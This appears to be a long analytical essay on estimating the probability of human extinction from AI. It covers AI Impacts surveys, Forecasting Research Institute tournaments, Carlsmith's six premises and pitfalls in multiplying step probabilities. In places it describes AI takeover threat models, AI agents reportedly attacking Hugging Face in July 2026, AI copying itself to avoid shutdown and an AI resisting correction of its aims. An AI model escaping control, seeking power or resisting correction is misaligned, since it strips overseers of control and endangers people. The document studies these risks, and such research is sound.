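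If a government can wait to decide, the width of the range also matters, because a wider range leaves more to learn. Suppose research could reveal whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%, and there is a one-in-five chance that it is 10%. The average is then about 2%, so a government that had to decide now shouldn't halt AI. If it does the research first, it has a one-in-five chance of discovering that a halt would save 300 million lives. The research is therefore worth 60 million expected lives, provided the answer comes in time to act. According to openparliament.ca, Yoshua Bengio gave Canadian parliamentarians similar advice. He told them that nobody has a crystal ball, so governments should invest in reducing the uncertainty while making sure to avoid the catastrophic outcomes.

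### What makes a number argued for

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain how they reached their numbers and what evidence they considered. This is a fair demand, and a forecaster can meet it without a validated model. She should say exactly what event she is forecasting and by when, show the steps that lead to it, give reasons for the probability of each step, and name evidence that would change her mind.

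A critic can argue more usefully with an estimate when the person who made it explains the steps behind it. Suppose two people both put the risk at 2%. One says that this feels about right. The other gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2046, a 20% chance of escaping control if it arrives, and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it escapes, and she explains each figure. She adds that she would halve the second figure if AI companies went three years without an agent breaking out of a test. Both people could be wrong, but if a critic convinces the second that the last step has only a 2% chance, her total falls to 0.2%.

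Her estimate is still a judgement because the three numbers she multiplied are guesses. Holmes could calculate his two-thirds because he knew how many busts there were.

Few of the best-known estimates meet this standard. Evan Hubinger's post gives an event and a deadline but doesn't set out the steps. In his reply to Cowen, Alexander supports his 33% mainly by saying that he has thought about the question a lot. Richards and colleagues give no number, but they treat the checkpoints on the way to extinction as red flags that would make them more worried.

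Naming this evidence in advance helps, because people can usually fit an event into their existing beliefs after it happens. Someone who said in 2024 that she would worry more if AI agents attacked a real company without being asked to would have had to raise her estimate in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that little evidence could change anyone's mind about the risk. That is less true now of whether AGI will arrive and whether people can control it, but still largely true of whether losing control would kill everyone.

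In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor said that if they believed this, they would support making a safe transition to AGI a global priority. They didn't believe it, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they don't think exam results even show whether AI can replace workers.

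## What surveys and forecasting tournaments have found

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field four times since 2016. In the autumn 2023 survey, 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues took part (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Most of them gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", each answering one of three randomly assigned versions of the question.

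| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Between 41% and 51% of researchers gave a probability of 10% or more, depending on the version of the question. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. The median describes a typical researcher's answer, but someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should adopt the mean.

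The wording clearly affected the answers. Extinction through losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, since the first is one case of the second. Yet the researchers asked about losing control gave a median twice as high. Because the groups were large and randomly assigned, the difference in means is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a particular danger probably made it easier to imagine. Adding the 100-year deadline lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, so either researchers think any such catastrophe would happen within a century or they paid little attention to the deadline.

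Nearly all the participants also answered a broader question, which asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. This is odd too, because assuming that such machines exist should make a catastrophe more likely. Perhaps the people who would otherwise have given the highest numbers gave lower ones because they had to leave room for good outcomes.

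The question about losing control most closely matches the risk of extinction from out-of-control AGI, because it excludes deliberate misuse. But it has no deadline, and a researcher could answer 10% while expecting everyone to survive under machine rule.

### The 2024 survey and the people who didn't answer

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people invited by mistake. For the question about AI advances, which set no deadline, the median was now 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave 10% or more, and 26% gave at least 25%.

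The median doubled in a little over a year, but the mean rose by only about two points, so opinion changed less than the median did. Because people favor round numbers, a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of respondents change their answers. All these answers predate 2025 and 2026, when AI improved quickly and agents began to break into real companies.

Only 15% of the people invited took part in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspects that researchers who aren't worried about AI were less likely to open the survey. If the 90% who didn't reply in 2024 were half as likely as those who did to give a chance of 10% or more, the share giving that answer would be about 28% of everyone invited, compared with 51% of those who replied.

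The survey may also be biased in the other direction. Portfolio reports that the organisers think they reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where the survey found its names. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive AI progress than people at those companies. Including more company researchers might therefore have raised the survey's average.

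*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a similar question before anyone had spoken, and the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. People who attend such an event are not typical, but the organisers had also changed the wording to ask about "unimpeded" AI advances.

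*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their agreement with the 2024 median adds little evidence, because the models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about p(doom) and probably the earlier surveys too.

Several other widely reported percentages measure something other than the risk of extinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a study in which more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years without further safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so a computer failure could qualify without killing anyone. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of 2,064 American adults polled in September 2026 said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. That 17% is the share of people who hold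 this belief, not the public's estimate of the risk.

### Experts against superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other dangers forecast the risks to humanity up to 2100. They discussed the risks in teams and could earn money by writing arguments that persuaded others.

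The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% for experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. Both groups therefore thought that most AI catastrophes would leave many survivors. The experts also gave higher figures than the superforecasters for nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the difference was largest for AI. Participants hardly changed their minds after months of discussion.

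Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters didn't know the arguments. A survey of AI researchers, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), gives this some support. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 answered, about two-thirds of them academics. He asked how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, and their answers formed two clusters.

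People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can always turn it off, and that others exaggerate the danger. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as more like a new species and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.9 for the claim that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while AI safety researchers averaged 1.3.

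The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, which is central to the case for concern. Field concludes that any discussion of the risk should start by explaining such concepts. But the concern may have come before the knowledge, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The comparison also relies on only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme. If ignorance of the arguments explains the disagreement, sceptics who study them for long enough should become more worried.

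### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended most of the concerned group.

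All 22 estimated the chance that AI causes an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which the world's population stays below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is much closer to extinction than the AI Impacts wording, because it excludes a future in which people live comfortably under the rule of machines.

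The sceptics then read the main arguments for concern, questioned specialists, and held video calls with members of the other group, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little to even this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously.

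Ignorance of the arguments therefore can't explain why these people disagreed. But the researchers chose them because they disagreed, so the two medians aren't estimates of what experts or superforecasters think in general.

Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The groups also disagreed when the question did not require extinction. The median estimate of the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics.

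The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The sceptics were also less willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

Few of the sceptics would have called the danger negligible. One wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance.

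### What evidence by 2030 could settle

The participants' main task was to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would narrow their disagreement about the risk. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely a "yes" was and how a "yes" would change their estimate of the risk.

The best question for narrowing the gap between concerned and sceptical participants was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. A typical pair of one concerned and one sceptical participant differed by 22.7 percentage points. Learning the answer would reduce that to about 21.5 on average, closing about 5% of the gap.

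The average hides larger changes, so it doesn't show that evidence hardly matters. Suppose Ann puts the risk at 25% and Bob puts it at 1%, and both give a dangerous finding a 20% chance. If the finding occurs, Ann moves to 40% and Bob to 4%. If it doesn't, Ann moves to 21.25% and Bob to 0.25%.

| | Ann | Bob | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Dangerous finding (20% chance) | 40% | 4% | 36 points |
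| No such finding (80% chance) | 21.25% | 0.25% | 21 points |
| Average of the two outcomes | 25% | 1% | 24 points |

Ann and Bob would both learn something from either answer, and a dangerous finding would quadruple Bob's estimate. But the expected gap between their estimates doesn't change, because a consistent forecaster's possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, must average to her present estimate. If she expected to become more worried, she should be more worried already. As long as Ann remains more worried than Bob, a question can narrow the gap on average only if they also disagree about how likely the finding is.

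The study therefore gives good reason to expect the two camps to still disagree in 2030, even if some people learn something by then. Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much individuals expected to learn. At least half of each group had a question whose answer they expected to be at least 5% to 10% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. In the study's example of a question this informative, one answer would lower a concerned person's estimate of the risk from 25% to 6.2%, and the other would raise it to 29.7%.

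Measuring the gap in percentage points also makes the sceptics' changes of mind look small. A sceptic who goes from 0.1% to 1% has moved less than one point but now thinks the risk is ten times as large.

The result also covers only one question at a time. If five unrelated questions each closed 5% of the gap, together they would close about 23%. In practice their answers would overlap, because an AI that can copy itself is probably good at hacking too. More fundamentally, the questions that mattered most to the concerned group were about whether alignment research succeeds, whereas the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

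OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. This was the kind of real demonstration of dangerous behaviour that the sceptics said they wanted as evidence, although breaking into a company doesn't show that an AI could survive attempts to shut it down. A few years without such incidents would have been evidence for lower risk, because the concerned group said they would worry less if AI kept improving without showing dangerous abilities.

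### Putting the figures on the same scale

The studies use different periods, so their figures need converting before anyone can compare them with a 20-year estimate. The simplest method assumes that the risk is the same every year. A probability *p* over *T* years then becomes

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*T*)

over *t* years. A 5% chance over 100 years, for example, is 1 − 0.95^(20/100), or about 1%, over 20 years.

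| Group | Median | Outcome | Period | Over 20 years, at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 5% | Extinction or disempowerment | 100 years | 1% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.1% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | 20% | Extinction or permanent collapse | To 2100 | 5.6% |
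| Sceptical group, 2023 | 0.12% | Extinction or permanent collapse | To 2100 | 0.03% |

If the risk stayed constant, a 10% chance over 20 years would be about 0.5% a year, or 41% over a century. None of these groups has a median that high. But even the lowest figure in the last column is about 300 times one in a million.

The table leaves out the AI Impacts questions without a deadline because they give no period to convert. A researcher who answers 10% to one of them may be thinking of the next ten years or the next thousand, so her 20-year figure could be anything up to 10%. Newspapers that report that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction don't mention that the question has no deadline or that it also covers disempowerment.

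Assuming the same risk every year is reasonable for asteroids but not for AGI, which can't kill anyone before somebody builds it. Most of the danger probably comes in the years just after that, when people are still learning to control it. If they succeed, the risk may then be low for a long time.

Suppose someone puts the risk at 5% over 100 years, is sure that AGI will arrive in that time, and thinks all the danger falls within five years of its arrival. Her 20-year risk is 3.5% if she gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2041, but 0.5% if she gives it a 10% chance. Assuming constant risk over the 100 years gives about 1% in both cases.

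The method probably understates the gap between the two groups in the pairing study. If half of the concerned group's 20% falls before the end of 2046, which is plausible for people who expect AI to take over as the dominant force around 2045, their 20-year figure is 10% rather than 5.6%. For the sceptics, who expect AI to take over around 2450, even 0.03% may be too high.

More recent forecasts also put more of the risk in the next few decades than the constant-risk method would. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered in May and June 2026, just before the attack on Hugging Face.

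| If AI progress up to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance by 2100 would mean about a 3.4% chance by 2050. The median expert said 5% by 2050, which puts half of the risk through 2100 in the next 24 years.

These figures are for catastrophe, and extinction is less likely. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe. Applying that ratio here gives a chance of extinction by 2050 of about 1.25% if progress is rapid and 0.25% if it is slow. This estimate is rough because it combines two different panels and may count cases where people use AI to kill each other.

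### Whose figures deserve trust

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved in much less than 20 years. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions about world politics that resolve within two years. In one large comparison, the average question was open for 214 days. Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that experts could still beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of question, but they were much less accurate than over two years, and none of the questions was about anything like AGI.

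AI researchers know the technology better but have no particular skill at forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, and their survey gives an example. Researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Researchers whose answers to nearly the same question differ by 69 years are unlikely to have precise views on extinction.

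The wording of a question can greatly change the answers of people without training in probability. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are probably less suggestible, but some may also say 5% when they mean only that the chance is small.

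The people who give these estimates also influence one another. In the pairing study, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether their peers would change their minds about AI by 2030. Being swayed by peers can be sensible, because a colleague who changes her mind may have seen new evidence. But 11 people who influenced one another provide less evidence than 11 people who reached the same answer separately.

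Part of the disagreement can now be checked, because participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast AI progress. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, ten years earlier than the median superforecaster expected and five years earlier than the median expert did.

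The Forecasting Research Institute published a fuller scoring of the tournament in September 2025. On four questions about AI progress, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI Impacts' respondents seem to have underestimated it too, since in each new survey they have given an earlier date for when machines will outperform people at every task, moving from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024.

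This is a good reason to raise only the part of the superforecasters' estimates that depends on how soon AGI arrives. If a superforecaster who puts the 20-year risk at 0.1% decides that AGI is three times as likely to arrive by 2046 as she used to think, her estimate rises to 0.3%. To reach 10%, she would also have to think that AGI, once it exists, is about 33 times as likely to kill everyone as she used to think, and a mathematics medal is little evidence of that.

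Experts forecast AI progress better than superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's short-range questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on those questions and how likely they thought extinction was, so the experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that they are right about extinction either.

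## How an estimate is built from steps

A single percentage given in a survey doesn't show how the person reached it. If one person puts the chance that out-of-control AGI kills everyone by the end of 2046 at 12%, and another puts it at 0.04%, they may disagree about when AGI will arrive, whether people can control it, or what happens if they can't. We can find out where they disagree by asking them about each step separately. The answers below are invented.

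| Step, given the ones before it | Higher estimate | Lower estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by the end of 2046 | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| People lose control of it by then | 30% | 2% | 15 |
| Everyone dies as a result by then | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| **Total** | **12%** | **0.04%** | **300** |

The totals differ by a factor of 300 because the two people's answers differ by factors of 2, 15 and 10, which multiply to 300. The arrival of AGI accounts for very little of this. If the sceptic accepted the other person's 80%, her total would only rise from 0.04% to 0.08%, and the two totals would still differ by a factor of 150. If she instead accepted the 30% chance of losing control, her total would rise to 0.6%, and if she accepted both of the last two answers, it would rise to 6%.

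None of the sceptic's answers is extreme. People often give a 2% or 5% chance to things they consider unlikely but possible. Her total is as low as one in 2,500 only because she multiplies such numbers together. Whether we should trust it depends on how she chose the steps and whether she estimated each one in light of the others.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in April 2021. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, science or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. Carlsmith estimated the chance that each of six premises would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

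| Premise | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
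| This permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises lower the total most. On the third, he expected it to be very hard to give an AI exactly the aims its makers want. But the AI only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought testing would expose many of the systems that would misbehave. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, which is far short of ending human control. He thought things would look dire by then, but that the world might still respond effectively.

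Carlsmith warned readers not to rely heavily on these numbers. When he tried the lowest and highest probabilities he found plausible for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%. His best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worried that his story was "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discussed it with were already concerned about AI.

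In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. Bates couldn't find revised figures for the individual premises, but they needn't have changed much. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points or less, to 75%, 90%, 45%, 75% and 50%, would more than double the total, to 10.8%.

A commenter under the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that even the original 5% meant being 95% confident that no such disaster would happen by 2070, which seemed like a lot. But Carlsmith didn't consider any single premise very unlikely; the highest chance he gave to one being false was 60%. Someone can be fairly unsure about each of several premises and still be quite confident that they won't all turn out to be true.

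The event he estimates differs from extinction by 2046 because it has 24 more years to happen and doesn't require anyone to die. He mentions extinction as one way an AI could disempower people, but says an AI could also gain power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services. If half of his risk falls before the end of 2046, and everyone dies by then in half of those cases, his original 5% becomes about 1.3% and his later estimate becomes more than 2.5%. Both halves are guesses, and he might reject them.

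### Other ways to divide the question

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the steps to get a total. One entry in a 2023 essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, instead starts with a total and divides it up. The total is a 26% chance that AGI causes a global catastrophe if someone builds it by 2070, based largely on Metaculus forecasts. The entry divides this among scenarios that differ in how fiercely developers compete, how quickly AI improves, whether one system dominates and whether the systems are aligned. About 9 of the 26 percentage points go to loss of control, and 17 to other causes, such as an engineered pandemic. Leaving out catastrophes from which humanity would recover reduces these to 5.7% for loss of control and 6.0% for the rest, or about 12% altogether.

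Dividing a total risk among separate dangers makes it harder to exaggerate all of them at once, because the shares have to add up to the total. But it can't correct an error in the 26% total. If the Metaculus forecasts were ten times too high, the 5.7% for loss of control would be ten times too high as well. The 5.7% also assumes that AGI arrives. If the chance of that by 2070 is 65%, the overall risk from loss of control is 3.7%, which still includes catastrophes that don't kill everyone.

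Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask how humanity could survive. Their paper, *AI Survival Stories*, describes four layers of protection, all of which must fail for AI to destroy humanity. Scientific barriers might prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI. If they don't, humanity might ban it. If there is no lasting ban, the AI's goals might keep it from destroying us. If they don't, people might detect and disable the dangerous systems.

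If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, the risk is one in 10,000, and if each has a 10% chance, it is 66%. The optimist (90%) and the pessimist (10%) differ by a factor of nine on how likely each layer is to fail, so they differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561, on the total risk.

Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%. They argue that anyone who gives extremely powerful AI at least a 20% chance of emerging can put the risk below 5% only if they are at least 75% confident that one of the last two layers will hold. This is correct, but that confidence seems easy to reach for someone who expects engineers to solve most of the problem and governments to catch most of what they miss. Showing that this is too optimistic requires evidence about alignment and oversight, which the arithmetic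 can't provide.

They also look a few thousand years ahead. The first two layers would be much stronger over 20 years, because a scientific barrier or a ban would only have to last until 2046. One of their examples gives the four layers a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of working, for a risk of 21.6%. If scientific barriers had a 50% chance of lasting until 2046, and nothing else changed, the risk would fall to 12%. Even that would be too high an estimate of the chance that out-of-control AGI kills everyone, since they also count deliberate misuse and outcomes that leave many people alive.

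Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for two routes to disaster. They write

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives within a chosen period, p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, and p₃ is the chance that it is misaligned when it does. The last number, p₄, covers an AI whose aims are good at first but which can't correct them when circumstances change. For example, rapid economic growth might start to damage the climate, and the AI might resist changing course.

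If all four probabilities are 50%, the first route has a 12.5% chance and the second adds 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Counting only the first route would miss a third of the risk. Carlsmith recognised the same problem and said his premises give a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some were false.

Growiec and Prettner also choose values that reproduce well-known people's estimates. For example, they get 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure, by setting p₁ at 20% and the others at 10%. They say these values are only illustrations that nobody should attribute to the people concerned. Many sets of values give the same total, so you can't tell from a p(doom) of 20% which steps someone is worried about. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked experts for the four numbers, although Bates had surveyed people about a very similar set of steps.

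Their formula counts permanent disempowerment as doom, so it has no separate step for everyone dying. Someone who accepts their 19% estimate but thinks a misaligned takeover has a 50% chance of killing everyone within the period should put the extinction risk at about 9%. If that chance is 5%, the extinction risk is about 0.9%.

| Calculation | Result | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5%, later over 10% | Permanent disempowerment | By 2070 |
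| Contest essay | 5.7% from loss of control | Catastrophe without recovery | If AGI arrives by 2070 |
| Cappelen and colleagues | At least 5% | Extinction, drastic depopulation or loss of autonomy, including by misuse | A few thousand years |
| Growiec and Prettner | No estimate of their own | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Chosen by the user |

The first three results look similar, but they answer different questions, so their agreement isn't evidence that 5% is right.

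### Two mistakes in multiplying

Suppose a commuter gets to work on time 99 days out of 100. She tries to calculate this by multiplying the chances of ten steps: the alarm rings, she gets up, she finds her keys, the train comes, and so on. Each step seems very likely but not certain, so she gives each a 95% chance, and the result is only 60%. To get the right answer, she would have to give each step 99.9%, and few people are comfortable being that sure of anything.

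Splitting an event into enough steps can produce a low estimate, whether or not the person doing it wants one. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. If we added four premises to Carlsmith's list and gave each a 90% chance, his estimate would fall from 5.1% to 3.4%. That would be justified if the new premises described real obstacles, but not if the old ones already implied them.

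Asking people to estimate the overall probability as well as the probability of each step can help check for this mistake. Bates did this with 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. He adapted Carlsmith's steps, added one to exclude deliberate misuse, and asked everyone to assume that AGI gets built.

| | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the average answers for each step | 18.7% | 29.6% |
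| Average of the direct answers | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Multiplying the steps gave a lower result than the direct answers in both groups, by about a fifth in one and a quarter in the other. We would expect this if people underrate each step, but the difference is far too small to explain why estimates of the risk differ by factors of 100 or more. The direct answers might also be higher because they include routes to disaster that the steps leave out. Most of these people were already worried about AI, so the survey can't show how a sceptic's two answers would compare.

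Carlsmith tried to reduce the problem by restating his argument with fewer premises, and also in terms of how things could go well. But he still wanted to divide the question into steps because, as he wrote in the discussion of the *Draft report*, judging a claim as a whole can hide how many things have to be true at once.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* also objects to the report's framing, arguing that it should have asked how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how likely it is to avoid one catastrophe. The objection is a good one if a low estimate for 2070 is used as a reason to relax about the long run. It has less force against a 20-year estimate, because humanity could easily survive through 2046 without reaching such a state.

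The second mistake, which also affects the sceptics' argument from checkpoints, is to treat linked steps as if they were independent. Suppose AGI has arrived, and it is equally likely to be far more capable than people or only about as capable. The far more capable kind has a 50% chance of escaping control and, if it escapes, a 60% chance of killing everyone. For the other kind, these chances are 2% and 10%. The overall risk is

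(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1) = 15.1%.

Nearly all of this comes from the far more capable kind.

Someone who thinks about each step separately might average the two chances of escape to get 26%, average the two chances of killing everyone to get 35%, and multiply the averages to get 9.1%. The 26% is right, but the 35% is too low because it ignores that an escape is evidence of a more capable AGI. If an AGI has escaped, there is a 96% chance that it is the far more capable kind, so the chance that it kills everyone is about 58%.

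Links between steps can also lower the risk. Carlsmith expects serious failures to lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led the United States to rely less on nuclear power. A trillion-dollar disaster would show that AI is dangerous but also give governments a strong reason to stop it. Anyone estimating the chance of the next step has to account for both effects.

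### Whether averages mislead

Bates thinks people overestimate the risk because they multiply single best guesses and ignore how uncertain each one is. He had a computer pick one of his respondents' answers at random for each step, multiply them, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The ordinary average was perhaps 15%. His best estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of *n* numbers multiplied together.

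Low estimates are common because a single step with a low probability is enough to produce one. Four steps at 60% and a fifth at 10% multiply to about 1.3%. A high probability at a later step can't raise the total, because even a step that is certain leaves it unchanged.

He is right about that, but it doesn't follow that the risk is 1.6%. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.02%. The ordinary average is about 10%, and the geometric mean is about 0.6%. Imagine 10,000 planets in this position. About 1,000 of the 5,000 facing a 20% risk die out, along with about one of the other 5,000. That is about 10% of the planets, which matches the ordinary average. Someone using the geometric mean would have expected about 63 to die out.

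As with the ten-year halt, a decision that depends on expected deaths needs the ordinary average. Here that gives about 800 million expected deaths, while the geometric mean gives about 50 million. Like the logarithmic midpoint between 10% and negligible, the geometric mean also depends heavily on how small the lower number is, and it would be zero if the lower risk were zero. Bates had to replace answers of 0% with 1% before he could run his calculation.

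His method comes from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why we haven't found aliens. He explains it with Scott Alexander's example, in which God flips a coin and creates either 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none. The average is misleading there because it is a number of civilisations, and we want the chance that there are any. In the AI case, the numbers being averaged are already chances of the event, so the chance we want is their average, weighted by how plausible each one is.

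Bates's median of about 3% shows that his average depends heavily on a minority of very bad cases. The worst 5% of his results alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the average. That is a good reason to find out whether we are in one of those cases, as he recommends, but anyone who sets policy by the median ignores how bad they are.

Geometric means are better suited to combining forecasts. If several forecasters have looked at the same evidence, the geometric mean of their odds may summarize their collective view well. The case of 20% and 0.02% is different, because there we believe one of the figures is right but don't know which.

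A bigger problem is that the simulation mixes different people's answers. Suppose an optimist gives each of two steps a 10% chance and a pessimist gives each 90%. Multiplying the steps gives totals of 1% for the optimist and 81% for the pessimist, which average 41%. If a computer combines their answers at random, half of the results pair one person's 10% with the other's 90%, and the average falls to 25%. Bates admits that his method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are linked.

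The survey is more informative about where people disagree. The experts and the whole group gave similar answers to most questions. The main exception was whether a misaligned AGI that had gained the power to do a lot of damage would permanently disempower humanity. On average, the experts put the chance at 76% and the whole group put it at 57%. Like Carlsmith's estimate, this question is about disempowerment, and it has no deadline.

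### Starting from base rates

Forecasters often begin with how frequently similar things have happened, then consider what is special about the case. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried this for extinction caused by superhuman AGI. He collected several reference classes and estimated the risk each implies for the first 10 and 50 years after such an AI appears. The 20-year risk should be between the two.

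| Reference class | First 10 years | First 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.001% | 0.005% |
| AI systems so far | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| New species much more intelligent than others | 1.6% | 6.7% |

The highest figure is more than 1,000 times the lowest. All of them are risks given that superhuman AGI exists, so anyone forecasting the risk by 2046 has to multiply them by the chance that someone builds it and allow for the years before that happens.

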